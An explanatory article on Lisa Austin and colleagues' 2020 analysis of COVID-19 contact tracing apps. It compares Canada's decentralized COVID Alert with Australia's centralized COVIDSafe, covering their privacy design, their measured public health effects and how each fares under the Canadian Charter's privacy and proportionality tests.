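# Lisa Austin on COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps and Pandemic Privacy

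## What did Lisa Austin write about contact tracing apps, and how did the apps work?

Lisa M. Austin is a professor of law at the University of Toronto. In 2020, as governments looked for a way out of the first COVID-19 lockdowns, she and her colleagues wrote about contact tracing apps, which were phone apps for finding people who had been near someone with the virus. Canada launched one such app, COVID Alert, on 31 July 2020. It used software that Apple and Google had built into their phones, and it warned users of a possible exposure without telling health officials whom it had warned. Austin and her co-authors thought the app was worth using, but that its strict privacy design sacrificed some public health benefits. They also thought that the Canadian constitution did not specifically require this design, and that Apple and Google had in effect chosen it for the country.

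Austin works on privacy law, property law and legal theory, and holds a doctorate in philosophy. In 2020, she was a research lead at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (MacInnis, 2020). Her Faculty of Law staff profile, *Lisa Austin*, still listed her as an associate director of the institute in March 2026, but Harvard's Berkman Klein Center writes that she "recently served" as one.

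### The texts

*Test, Trace, and Isolate* (Tanguay-Renaud, Austin et al., 2020), a brief dated 22 May, is the fullest of the 2020 texts. It examined what an app could add to the work of human contact tracers, how each design would affect privacy, and how the two should be weighed under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Its seven authors were François Tanguay-Renaud of Osgoode Hall Law School, Austin, Vincent Chiao and Martha Shaffer of Toronto's law faculty, Beth Coleman of its Faculty of Information, the computer engineer David Lie, and Andrea Slane of Ontario Tech University. Canada's privacy commissioners had already told governments to keep their pandemic measures necessary and proportionate. Tanguay-Renaud, Austin and colleagues wanted to give those two words their constitutional meaning, and concluded that a carefully built app with proper safeguards might have a role.

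A week later, on 29 May, the authors briefed the federal justice minister, David Lametti, for an hour over Zoom. In Osgoode Hall Law School's press release, *Test, Trace, and Isolate* (2020), Tanguay-Renaud called the minister "very receptive", above all to the point that an app's effectiveness matters when judging its intrusion on privacy. In York University's version of the release, also titled *Test, Trace, and Isolate* (2020), Tanguay-Renaud said only that they "discussed" the point. Both versions come from the authors' side, and neither is evidence that the brief changed the app.

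MacInnis's feature, which the law faculty republished on 23 July, quotes mainly Lie. Austin makes only one point in it, that lawyers need to understand the technology as well as the legal framework to judge such apps properly. On 29 July she, Lie, Slane and Chiao discussed the brief on a panel at the David Asper Centre for Constitutional Rights. Chen, a law student, wrote in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Uncharted Constitutional Waters*, a summary of the event, that Austin argued nobody had examined Apple and Google's role closely enough.

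Austin, Lie and the political scientist Wendy H. Wong (2020) made that complaint the subject of *Who controls the reins of Big Tech's COVID Alert app?*, an article published in the Toronto Star on 6 August, six days after the launch. They said they would download the app themselves but objected to how its design had come about. Three years later Austin (2023) published *COVID-19 and the Data Governance Gap*, a review article for the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* and the only one of these texts she wrote alone. In it, she used the apps as a leading example of unsettled questions about who should control flows of data.

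### Tracing by hand

Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues began by describing how health staff were already tracing contacts without an app. A contact tracer asks each newly diagnosed person for the names and contact details of everyone who came close. In the spring of 2020, "close" meant within six feet for at least 15 minutes, at any time since 48 hours before the patient's first symptoms. The tracer then calls those people, explains the risk and asks them to isolate and watch for symptoms, without saying who exposed them.

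Practical help also starts with the call. A person who has to stay at home may need food, or care for a child or an elderly parent. The authors quote Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who counted such help among the best practices of contact tracing and wanted health services to treat the patient as "the VIP of the program". Talking to people also gives the health authority some idea of whether they are isolating or going for a test.

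Tracing by hand is slow and depends on what the patient knows. With a disease that spreads this easily, a delay of a day or more gives an infected contact time to infect others, and patients can't name a stranger who stood behind them in a long line at the grocery store. In early May 2020, Ontario was still recording about 200 new cases of community transmission a day despite the lockdown, and its tracers could not find the source of many of them. An app that immediately alerted strangers as well as friends could in principle help with both problems, provided those people stayed home until they could get a test.

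### What a phone can record

Location data show where a phone or its owner was. They can come from GPS, from the cell towers that a phone contacts, or from records that other people hold, such as card payments and airline passenger lists. Many phones already keep a location log for their map software. During an interview with a contact tracer, a patient could use this log to help remember where they had been. Proximity data show only that two phones were near each other. Phones usually collect them by exchanging short-range Bluetooth radio signals and estimating distance from signal strength.

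Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues considered proximity data easier to protect than location data because they do not reveal a person's movements, but pointed out that they can still expose social contacts. Proximity data are also cruder. Lie told MacInnis that Bluetooth cannot distinguish two people in an elevator from two people in separate cars at a red light.

A human tracer starts with a known case and works outward to particular people, whereas an app has to log the encounters or movements of all its users in advance, because nobody knows yet which of them will matter. The authors called this a "bulk surveillance" technique and judged digital tracing more invasive than manual tracing for that reason. How invasive it is in practice depends on who can read the log, and the Canadian and Australian apps differed on this.

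### Twenty minutes on a bus: the Apple-Google system

Suppose two strangers, Anna and Paul, sit side by side on a Toronto bus for 20 minutes, and Anna tests positive for COVID-19 three days later. The ride is long enough to count as close contact. A human tracer could learn about the ride from Anna but couldn't identify Paul, because she doesn't know who he is.

Now suppose Anna and Paul both have COVID Alert. The Government of Canada's *COVID Alert* (2021), the official privacy assessment, describes the following steps. Once a day, each phone generates a random number called the temporary exposure key. Every five to twenty minutes, it uses that key to derive a new code, called the rolling proximity identifier, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth while listening for other phones' codes. During the ride, Paul's phone stores the codes Anna's phone sends out, and hers stores his. A code contains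 no name, phone number or place, and because the codes keep changing, an eavesdropper could not easily link them to one phone. At this stage, the phones send nothing to a server. They store the codes in a protected layer of the operating system that other apps cannot access.

When Anna's test comes back positive, her provincial health authority gives her a one-time key to type into the app. The federal server checks that the key is valid, which stops people from reporting infections they do not have, and then erases its record of the key. The app asks Anna whether she wants to share her daily exposure keys, and the operating system asks her again. If she agrees both times, her phone uploads the exposure keys from the last 14 days. By February 2021 she could also enter the date her symptoms began, and the app would then send only the keys for the days when she was probably most infectious.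 The codes her phone picked up from other people stay on her phone.

Paul's phone downloads newly uploaded keys at least once a day. It regenerates the codes each key produced and compares them with the codes it has stored over the past two weeks. When Anna's codes match, the phone checks the signal strength and length of the encounter against the app's threshold, which the Prime Minister of Canada gave at launch as about two metres for at least 15 minutes. The encounter meets the threshold, so the phone shows Paul a warning with his province's advice on what to do next. Paul decides whether to get a test or stay at home. Because the matching happens on his phone, the server's data cannot show that the two phones ever met.

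### The same ride with COVIDSafe

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, also used Bluetooth, but it passed its results to human contact tracers. In May 2020, Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues described how it worked. Each user entered a name, mobile number, postcode and age range, from which the system created an encrypted reference code. When two users came near each other, each phone recorded the other's reference code, the date and time, the length of the encounter and the signal strength. The app encrypted these records so that even the phone's owner could not read them, and deleted them after 21 days if no contact had tested positive.

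After testing positive, Anna could upload her records to a government data store. Health staff could then use Paul's code to look up his registration details. A health official would call him, rather than his phone warning him automatically. The official could ask about things Bluetooth doesn't measure, such as how stuffy the bus was, and offer him the same help as any other contact.

| Who | COVID Alert | COVIDSafe |
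|---|---|---|
| Anna | Her test result, but not whom the app warned | Her test result, but not the contents of her encrypted records |
| Paul | That he was near an infected user, without a name | What the health official tells him, normally without a name |
| Health authority | Anna's result, from the test itself; nothing about Paul | Anna's result, Paul's name and number, and the time and length of their contact |
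| National government | That someone in the province tested positive, and Anna's random keys | The registration details of every user |
| Apple and Google | No access to the data, according to the Canadian government | No part in the exchange, since the app did not use their system |

The Government of Canada acknowledged that COVID Alert's anonymity had limits. Someone who had met only one or two people in two weeks might guess whose infection had triggered an exposure warning. An attacker with Bluetooth receivers at every intersection in a city could reconstruct the path of a user's phone after she uploaded her keys. The government considered this possible but very unlikely because of the equipment required and the risk of getting caught. According to the Government of Canada's *COVID Alert privacy notice (Google-Apple Exposure Notification)*, the app also reported some totals, including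 how many users had received an exposure warning and how many of those then entered a one-time key.

Australia relied more on law to protect privacy, because the government held a register of names. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing, keep it in the country, and destroy it when the pandemic ended. It also promised to make it a crime to require the app as a condition of employment or service. The legislation was still a draft when the seven authors wrote, but Chen reports that Australia had passed it by the 29 July panel.

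### Two meanings of "centralized"

People called COVIDSafe centralized and COVID Alert decentralized, but Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues noticed that these words had two meanings. They could refer to where the data are stored, in a central database or on individual phones. They could also refer to who starts the disclosure, an authority or the user, so an app can be centralized in one sense but not the other.

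COVID Alert has a central server, but it holds only the keys of people who chose to report a positive test, with no record of who met whom. Australia's COVIDSafe leaves the contact records on the phones until a user uploads them, so in the bus example Anna has to act first under either system. COVIDSafe counts as centralized because the government has the register from the beginning, and because after the upload officials hold the record of Anna's contacts and decide whom to call. Apple and Google barred apps that used their system from adopting a centralized design or collecting location data. They had also started calling their product "exposure notification" instead of contact tracing. The authors thought this was probably because it ran alongside the human tracers and gave them no information to use.

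### COVID Alert, from announcement to launch

Apple and Google had announced their joint project on 10 April 2020. On 18 June, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada announced a free and voluntary national app that would use it, with testing to begin in Ontario. The Ontario government had developed the first version from code by volunteers at the e-commerce company Shopify. The Canadian Digital Service, a federal technology unit, took over the lead, and BlackBerry was to review the security. Trudeau said that the government had consulted the federal privacy commissioner. The commissioner's office indicated in response that it had not approved the app, according to The Wire Report's *Privacy commissioner hasn't approved new gov't contact tracing app* (2020).

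The government had planned to launch the app on 2 July but missed that date by four weeks. Schwartz (2020) reported in *Federal COVID-19 app launches after month-long delay*, for the news site The Logic, that during those weeks the government tried without success to sign up provinces other than Ontario. The privacy review was also still under way, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada received an updated privacy notice on 22 July and a revised privacy assessment on 27 July. When the app came out on 31 July, the commissioner, Daniel Therrien, supported it, and CTV News quoted him as saying "I will use it."

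Anyone in Canada could download COVID Alert that day, but only people in Ontario could report a diagnosis through it. If Anna and Paul had taken their bus in Winnipeg, Anna would have had no one-time key to enter, so the app would not have alerted Paul.

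## What did the privacy-protective design cost public health?

After the bus ride, COVID Alert could warn Paul, but a contact tracer could not learn about him from the app. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues saw this separation from human tracing as the main public health drawback of a decentralized app. COVID Alert prevented few infections, and officials struggled to measure even those. But the design explains only part of that result. An app in England and Wales that used the same Apple-Google system probably prevented several hundred thousand infections or more, whereas Australia's centralized COVIDSafe found almost nobody human tracers had missed.

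### The case for working with human tracers

In May 2020, Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues argued that an app should make human contact tracing faster and more complete, and they judged each feature by whether it served that goal. An app that helps tracers might need its users' phone numbers, which an app that only warns users does not need.

They did not think software could take over the tracers' work. Besides arranging food or child care, a tracer can judge how risky an encounter was. They quoted one of the main developers of Singapore's app, TraceTogether, who said that even a short meeting in a badly ventilated room often counts as close contact, although it falls below an app's threshold. Tracers can also act before a test result arrives, for example by calling the contacts of a patient's close relative who is probably infected too. The developer still expected an app without human tracers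 to do better than no system.

The Apple-Google system gave the health authority little data. A tracer interviewing Anna could not check whether Paul's warning made sense or call him to see how he was managing. The authors therefore saw a good public health case for a central register and for adding location data to proximity data.

They also noted that a health authority holding app data centrally would know more about more people than it could through human tracing, because an app logs the encounters of all its users. They therefore considered a centralized app more invasive, but did not recommend either design outright. Lie told U of T Engineering News that COVID Alert "leans heavily on the side of privacy protection", which he welcomed, but that its potential as a health tool was "not fully realized".

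### What Bluetooth gets wrong

In Lie's example of the elevator and the red light, only the people in the elevator share the same air. COVID Alert did not show users when or where an exposure happened, so they could not easily rule out a false alarm themselves.

Red lights rarely last 15 minutes, so the app's time threshold would have filtered out most encounters there. The threshold is less useful for neighbours. Cofone (2021), in *COVID Alert's Privacy Promises and Surveillance Risks*, notes that two people may sleep close together every night with a wall between them. The wall blocks the virus far better than the Bluetooth signal. Bluetooth also can't detect a mask or a plexiglass screen.

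It also misses real exposures. Ray (2021) explains in *Just Plain Dumb?* that a phone's signal can drop sharply when its owner turns around or puts it in a bag, while the reflective surfaces of a train car can strengthen it. False alarms may send people into needless quarantine and teach them to ignore the app. Missed exposures may reassure people who should be careful, and Cofone warned that an app that misses many exposures could be worse than no app.

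Even so, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) found that users who had recently received a warning had higher odds of reporting a positive test than users who had not. Their odds were usually more than three times as high, and never less than 2.4 times as high. Warned users may have been more willing to take a test, which would exaggerate the difference, but the Bluetooth warnings were clearly better than chance at identifying infected users.

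### How many contacts could the app cover?

An exposure warning requires the app on both phones. By the end of 2020, people had downloaded COVID Alert about 6 million times, equal to roughly 16% of Canada's population. If each download represents one person who uses the app, and users and non-users mix at random, the chance that both people in an encounter have it is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6%.

The first assumption is too generous, since many people who downloaded the app did not keep it running. Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the National COVID-19 Exposure Notification App* (2022) counted 6.61 million downloads by July 2021 but only 3.23 million active users. Some people had switched off Bluetooth or the app itself. According to the evaluation, about a third of Android phones shut the app down in the background to save power. The table repeats the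 calculation with other measures of use, taken from Kendall and colleagues and from Sun, Shaw and colleagues' *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (2022).

| Measure of use | Share of population | Encounters with the app on both phones |
|---|---|---|
| COVID Alert downloads, end of 2020 | 16% | 2.6% |
| COVID Alert downloads, July 2021 | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| COVID Alert active users, March 2021 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
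| COVID Alert users in Newfoundland and Labrador, spring 2021 | 22.8% | 5.2% |
| NHS app active users, December 2020 | 23% | 5.3% |

The assumption of random mixing is also unrealistic, but this error has the opposite effect. If friends and co-workers tend to make the same choice about using the app, it covers more encounters than the table shows. However, those encounters are concentrated in some groups, and other groups get almost no protection.

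Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues expected the gaps to affect older and poorer people without smartphones, and communities with reason to distrust government surveillance. Cofone added prisoners, refugees, homeless people and residents of care homes, whose living conditions also put them at higher risk of infection. Cashiers and bus drivers, by contrast, would get more false alarms because they meet so many people, and they can't work from home while they wait for a test.

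Giving data to tracers does not close such gaps by itself. New Zealand's app let people log the places they visited by scanning QR codes. In *Population and contact tracer uptake of New Zealand’s QR-code-based digital contact tracing*, Chambers, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024) found that during the Delta wave, patients of Asian ethnicity were 2.6 times as likely as Māori patients to generate the token needed to use these logs in contact tracing.

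### Too much privacy, or too little?

Bambauer and Ray (2020), two American law professors, made the public health complaint much more forcefully than the Canadian authors had. In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, they argued that governments and companies had put a "fetishized notion of individual privacy" ahead of collective health. Their main example was Covid Watch, a University of Arizona app that used the Apple-Google system. It could warn a student only if the infected person had also downloaded it, received a clinical diagnosis and reported the result. During outbreaks, the university ordered students to shelter in place but did not even strongly urge them to use the app.

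Bambauer and Ray wanted apps to combine Bluetooth with GPS, because the two make different errors, and to pool the data so that health experts could estimate each person's risk. Under their proposal, the law would restrict access to the data, limit its use to health purposes and require its destruction after the crisis. They opposed a legal duty to install the app, but would have let governments pay people to run it and let shops require it for entry.

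Bambauer and Ray pointed to South Korea, which traced contacts with phone locations, card records, camera footage and interviews. By the fall of 2020, it had about 500 recorded cases per million people, while the United States had more than 30,000. This comparison makes their proposal plausible but can't show how much the tracing data contributed, since South Korea also tested and quarantined people quickly and sent police to check on those in quarantine. Bambauer and Ray rejected the police visits and the publication of patients' movements.

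Cofone, a privacy scholar at McGill University, thought COVID Alert handled many privacy risks well and was probably the least invasive app that could still work, but he was concerned about the risks that remained. He doubted that its use would always be voluntary, because an employer or a shop could insist on it. He also considered true anonymity impossible, because whoever ran the server could link an uploaded key to the internet address it came from, and perhaps to a person. The government had already removed the word "anonymous" from the app's privacy statement after a review by the federal privacy commissioner.

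The Cybersecure Policy Exchange, a Canadian policy group whose report is on The Dais's website, was more satisfied. It had set five criteria for an app: Bluetooth without location data, decentralized storage, minimal data with early deletion, voluntary use backed by legislation, and transparency. It concluded that COVID Alert met all five, but it was still urging governments to pass the legislation the fourth required, so that one was at best partly met. The first two criteria also rule out the designs that Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues thought more useful to tracers, so an app could meet all five and still do little for public health. The group wanted apps only where they fed into a strong human tracing system, which COVID Alert could not do directly.

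### COVID Alert's results

Health Canada shut down COVID Alert on 17 June 2022, after more than 6.9 million downloads (Health Canada, 2022). The government had spent $21 million on the app by February 2022, according to iPhone in Canada's *Canada’s COVID Alert App Officially Disabled*. The Government of Canada's *COVID Alert performance metrics* gives the final counts. Provinces and territories generated 91,592 one-time keys between October 2020 and May 2022, and users entered 63,117 of them. The app issued 456,359 exposure warnings from late February 2021, when it began collecting such figures. At least 2,446 people who received a warning later entered a key of their own.

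By July 2021, health authorities in the participating provinces and territories had generated keys for only 5.0% of recorded cases, and users had entered keys for 3.7%, so the biggest loss came before anyone entered a key. About 8% of Canadians were active users. If they caught the virus as often as everyone else, fewer than half of the infected users reported it through the app. If 8% of the contacts of reported cases also used the app, it could have warned roughly three in every thousand contacts of known cases.

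Health Canada and the Public Health Agency of Canada attributed the shortage of keys mainly to how provinces handed them out. Each province had its own procedure, and overworked health staff had to fit it into their calls. Some patients didn't know how to get a key, and others were too ill to try. COVID Alert therefore relied on contact tracers to hand out keys, even though it gave the tracers no information.

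A different procedure might have helped without any change to the privacy design. When Colorado began texting a code to everyone who tested positive, the daily average rose from 20 codes to 5,000. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the share of cases with an entered key rose from 12.5% to 30.6% in one week of February 2021, while the chief medical officer was promoting the app on Twitter. The timing does not prove that the tweets caused the increase, but the app's design had not changed.

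Estimates of the infections prevented depend heavily on assumptions. Sun and colleagues, a team at McGill, multiplied five quantities:

- the number of warnings
- the share of warned people who were infected, which they set at 5% or 6%
- the share of onward transmission that a warning came early enough to prevent, about half
- the effectiveness of quarantine, set at 45% or 65%
- the number of later infections that each prevented infection would have led to.

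The app prevented an estimated 6,284 to 10,894 infections and 57 to 101 deaths in six provinces between March and July 2021. The prevented infections equal 1.6% to 2.9% of the cases recorded there in those months. The official evaluation reports the same infections as 0.44% to 0.76% because it divides by all Canadian cases since the pandemic began.

The second quantity looks too high. From April to July 2021, only about 1% of warnings led to a positive test that the user reported through the app. That figure is a minimum, because it omits infected people who never took a test or entered a key. But the true share would have to be at least five times that figure to match the model. At 1%, the lower estimate would fall to about 1,250 infections.

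The result for Newfoundland and Labrador is even less reliable. Sun and colleagues' upper estimate is that the app prevented 298 infections there, compared with 439 recorded cases. If 6% of the province's 564 warnings went to infected people, the app warned about 34 of them. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from assumed chains of later infections.

The official evaluation found that the app's limited data made its effect harder to demonstrate and prevented health officials from aiming measures at particular places or groups. This supports the earlier claim by Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues that health authorities would learn little from the app. The evaluation advised future governments to explore collecting more data, including personal information, while keeping privacy central. But the government also contributed to the uncertainty by setting no targets in advance and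 collecting no figures on warnings for the first seven months. It could have set targets and collected those figures even with a decentralized app.

Changes in testing then sharply reduced the supply of keys. Users entered 12,252 keys in December 2021 but only 1,405 in February 2022. Most provinces had restricted laboratory PCR tests to hospital patients, health workers and others at high risk, and a positive rapid test did not qualify a user for a key, as ABC 17 News reported.

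### The same system in England and Wales

The NHS COVID-19 app also ran on the Apple-Google system, so it shows what a decentralized app could do under other conditions. Kendall and colleagues estimated that its warnings prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, from September 2020. Under other plausible assumptions, their estimate of cases prevented ranged from 450,000 to 1.4 million. Some of the researchers worked at the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app.

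This is also a model, much like the Canadian one. It assumes, with little data on how people actually behaved, that warned users cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards. Better evidence comes from a change of settings in October 2020, which produced 2.9 times as many warnings per reported case. An earlier study found that the app's estimated effect then grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, roughly as expected if the warnings were preventing infections, though restrictions were also changing that fall.

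The two models imply a similar benefit per warning. England and Wales had about seven warnings for each infection prevented, and the six Canadian provinces had between six and eleven. Sun and colleagues took some of their assumptions from British research, which partly explains the similarity. Still, the main difference was the number of warnings, with 7 million in a year in England and Wales and fewer than half a million in 15 months in Canada.

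Factors other than the privacy design produced that gap. England and Wales had more people and many more infections, and a larger share of them actively used the app. Reporting was also easier. Positive results from tests ordered through the NHS app entered it automatically, and people tested elsewhere received a code with their result. Users could also apply for self-isolation payments through the app. The NHS app therefore had some of the links to testing and support that Canada's lacked, although tracers still could not see whom it had warned.

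Running separately from human tracers even helped the app when infections surged. England had too few tracers to keep up, so they reached fewer contacts per case, while the app could handle any number. An app that has to wait for a health official each time slows down when the officials do. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues had stressed speed as a reason for using apps, but gave less attention to how relying on human staff could slow them down.

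### Did integration work better?

COVIDSafe passed its contacts to human tracers, as the May 2020 argument favoured, but it performed poorly. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* describes a study of all adult cases in New South Wales from May to November 2020. The app identified only 17 close contacts that tracers had not found, or 0.07% of the total. It detected 15% of the close contacts it should have found, and only 39% of those it flagged were close contacts. Tracers had to spend time sorting out the errors.

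This is a poor test of centralized design, however, because only 22% of the patients used the app and conventional tracers were already finding most contacts. Until June 2020, COVIDSafe also worked properly on iPhones only if users kept the phone unlocked with the app open on the screen, according to *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues had warned that Bluetooth was hard to use effectively without the Apple-Google system, which was closed to centralized apps, so Australia could not have both integration and reliable Bluetooth.

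Alberta declined COVID Alert and ran its own contact tracing app, ABTraceTogether, so it might have provided a comparison within Canada. But the federal evaluation did not examine other governments' work, and Sun and colleagues modelled only provinces that used COVID Alert.

Research on contact tracing as a whole has not settled the matter. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* (2024) reviewed 37 studies of digital tracing, 24 of which were modelling studies. Nunns, Febrey and colleagues excluded models from *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* (2026) and found only five COVID-19 studies with a suitable comparison group. Two of these examined an error that delayed the tracing of about 16,000 English cases. One linked the delay to more infections and deaths, while the other found slightly more hospital admissions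 among the patients' direct contacts but no effect on deaths.

Another of the five studies, a randomized trial in Cameroon, comes closest to testing what Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues had in mind. An app sent each positive result to a tracing unit, whose staff interviewed the patient before the contacts received automated text messages. The trial, whose quality Nunns and colleagues rated as strong, found no improvement in case detection over manual tracing.

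## What did Canadian law require of a contact tracing app?

Whether an app works is also a legal question in Canada, because a government that limits a constitutional right must show that the limit achieves something worthwhile. In their May 2020 brief, Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues asked which Charter rights a contact tracing app might limit and how a government could justify those limits. They found no rule that an app must use the most private design available. In their analysis, the appropriate design depended largely on what the government wanted the app to do.

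### Search, seizure and consent

Section 8 of the Charter protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". In *R v Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that section 8 protects privacy in a person's home, body and information. Information gets the strongest protection when it reveals core details of someone's life. Contact tracers look for such details, including whom a patient met and whether the patient went to a church or a school.

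The court also counts anonymity as part of privacy. It said so in *R v Spencer* (2014), where police had identified an internet user through his service provider without a warrant. Anna and Paul, the strangers on the bus, are normally anonymous to each other and to the state, but an app's log could end that anonymity.

A government that forces people to hand over this kind of information needs legal authority. Courts can then review both the law and how officials use it in a particular case. The Supreme Court has sometimes approved search powers after the fact without a statute, but Austin and her co-authors considered legislation a more secure basis.

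COVID Alert and COVIDSafe were voluntary, and people can waive their own privacy rights. The authors therefore expected a voluntary app to satisfy section 8 fairly easily if it had reasonable safeguards and its users gave informed consent. Users would need to know the app's specific purposes, how long it kept their data, and whether anyone could identify them. The authors cited *R v Borden* (1994), in which a suspect gave police a blood sample for one sexual assault investigation without knowing that they wanted it for another. The Supreme Court held that he had not validly consented to the other use.

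Anna can waive her own privacy, but perhaps not Paul's. In *R v Marakah* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the sender of text messages could have a right to privacy in them even when police found them on the recipient's phone, and that one person cannot waive another's right. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues thought a lawyer could plausibly make the same argument about a patient who reveals their contacts. If a court agreed, the government would have to justify the practice as a limit on the contacts' rights.

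This difficulty is greatest in manual tracing, where Anna may name people who have not consented. Under COVIDSafe, Paul has at least registered for a contact tracing app, so he has arguably consented himself. Under COVID Alert, Anna uploads only her own keys, and the government learns nothing about Paul.

### Liberty and security

Section 7 of the Charter protects "life, liberty and security of the person". The state may interfere with these only in line with the "principles of fundamental justice", the basic standards of a fair legal system. The case law was undeveloped, but several courts had treated privacy as part of liberty or security.

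The authors therefore thought that even a voluntary app could limit section 7 rights if it collected too much data, made too many errors or protected its data badly. A false match, for example, might lead officials to quarantine the wrong person. The government would also have a heavier duty to protect people's information if it strongly encouraged them to use the app as a condition of easing other restrictions.

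The risk of a wrongful quarantine order depends on the app's design. Officials could not order Paul to stay home because of a COVID Alert warning, since they would not know he had received one. COVIDSafe gave them his name, so they could order him to quarantine, although a health official could discuss the encounter with him first.

The Charter does not generally bind private businesses. If Paul's employer made him install an app, he would have to rely on private sector data protection law, as Chen noted in her summary of the July 2020 panel.

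### The Oakes test

Section 1 of the Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights if a government can justify them in "a free and democratic society". Courts decide this with the Oakes test, which the Supreme Court set out in *R v Oakes* (1986). The government must first have a "pressing and substantial" objective. It must then show that its measure is proportionate, in three steps:

- rational connection: the measure helps to achieve the objective
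- minimal impairment: no measure that limits rights less would reasonably achieve the objective
- final balancing: the benefits outweigh the harm.

Most of the public debate about apps was over how much data an app should collect and who should see it, which are questions of minimal impairment. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues pointed out that this step requires only the most private design that meets the public health objective, even if a more private design exists.

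Suppose a court finds that COVID Alert and COVIDSafe both limit privacy rights, and the government's stated goal is to help human tracers. Controlling a deadly epidemic is clearly a pressing objective, and COVIDSafe is rationally connected to it because it gives tracers Paul's name and number. Someone challenging COVIDSafe would argue that COVID Alert is less intrusive, but the government could reply that COVID Alert gives tracers nothing and so does not serve the same goal. COVIDSafe could still fail if another design helped tracers with less data, such as an app that warned Paul and let him choose whether to send them his number.

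COVID Alert intrudes less on privacy, but even a small intrusion needs a rational connection to this goal, and the app does little to help contact tracers. According to Chen, the panel thought a government with this goal might find a decentralized app harder to justify.

If the goal is to warn people quickly, both apps can do it. But COVID Alert can warn Paul within about a day of Anna's upload without telling anyone his name, so a national register of names is hard to defend. The government would have to show that a call from a health official works substantially better, perhaps because people are more likely to follow advice from a person. Otherwise COVIDSafe would fail the minimal impairment test, though COVID Alert could pass it.

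An app that passes the earlier steps must still pass the final balancing, which weighs its benefits against its harm to privacy. A centralized app would have little benefit to justify its register if, like COVIDSafe in New South Wales, it found almost nobody whom human tracers had missed.

The least intrusive app that works thus depends largely on the goal, which a government can describe in more than one way. When Trudeau announced COVID Alert, he said it would alert users to exposures. According to The Wire Report, he also said it would give a better sense of where the virus was resurging if at least half the population used it. An app without location data was poorly suited to that purpose. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues based their analysis on the goal of helping tracers. Anyone who thinks fast warnings are a sufficient goal has much less reason to share their doubts about the decentralized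 design.

### Rights on both sides

The authors also objected to treating privacy as the only right at stake. Lockdowns already restricted movement and work on a scale Canadians had never experienced. Isolation was especially hard on people who were poor, badly housed, mentally ill or living with an abuser. If contact tracing made it possible to lift restrictions, it would protect their liberty and security, and a court should count that in its favour. They would also have counted wider benefits, including jobs, education and less inequality.

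This argument depends on a real link between the app and the end of restrictions. It was made only for a situation in which widespread contact tracing was a practical requirement for reopening. An app that prevents few infections does little to make reopening possible, however harmful the lockdown was.

In May 2020, policy makers could not reliably predict how well different app designs would work, so Austin and her co-authors thought it unreasonable to demand definitive proof that one design was the least intrusive. But they thought a government still needed a reasonable belief, and not just speculation, that its app would be effective. They did not conclude whether an app would be justified under section 1, since that would depend on the facts of the particular app.

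The panel doubted that judges would make the final decision. Courts have developed privacy rights mainly in criminal cases, and might give them less weight in a health emergency. They were unlikely to interfere with the government's decision if people widely saw the app as effective, and the government would probably act without a court order if people saw it as a failure.

### The commissioner and the "privacy-first" case

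The federal privacy commissioner had published his own framework for pandemic measures in April 2020. According to Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues, it called for legal authority, limited purposes, safeguards, openness, oversight and limited retention of data, as well as necessity and proportionality. They traced the last two requirements to constitutional law and international human rights norms. They thought the Charter gave a fuller picture because it also covered the rights that people were losing under lockdown.

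The commissioner's office had little time to apply the framework to COVID Alert, because it was still waiting for information from Health Canada when Trudeau announced the app. Therrien supported the app when it launched six weeks later, subject to continued monitoring of its privacy protections and effectiveness.

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Canadian consumer organization, put more emphasis on privacy. In *A “Privacy-First” Canadian Public Policy Approach to Digital Contact Tracing Technology* (2020), PIAC called for faster privacy law reform and interim measures to reduce the risks of contact tracing apps. Yet it described COVID Alert as "almost privacy-first" and recommended using it because its health benefits outweighed its privacy risks.

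PIAC's remaining concern was that a phone reveals its internet address when it contacts the app's server. A telecommunications company may be able to match that address to a subscriber, which is how police identified the user in *Spencer*. PIAC suggested that people use a virtual private network to hide the address until the telecommunications regulator dealt with the problem. It also wanted governments to monitor the app and shut it down if it proved ineffective.

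PIAC and the seven authors could therefore both accept COVID Alert, although PIAC wanted still more privacy protection and the authors worried about the effect on public health.

### Promises and statutes

The authors thought a more useful app would need stronger legal safeguards. They described legislation that would limit use of the data to contact tracing, set a strict end date and provide for oversight. They thought section 8 supported having such a law even for a voluntary app, because courts increasingly consider safeguards when deciding whether a search is reasonable.

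Purpose limits were a practical concern in Canada too. Alberta's app let users send a log of their encounters to the provincial health authority. Jill Clayton, Alberta's privacy commissioner, told a conference in June 2020 that she was mainly worried about secondary uses, such as enforcing quarantine or passing information to employers.

Australia and Singapore both had centralized apps but handled this risk differently. Australia passed legislation to back its promises about COVIDSafe data, including the promise to keep it out of law enforcement. Singapore's government had told TraceTogether users that their data would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 it disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament restricted that access to serious crimes the following month, after many people had already joined relying on the earlier assurance.

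The panel said section 8 of the Charter might protect users if police or immigration officials used app data without users' consent. But police with a warrant do not need consent, so a statute that forbids such use altogether protects users more than a privacy notice does. COVID Alert's server had no list of contacts for police to obtain.

### Did privacy law get in the way?

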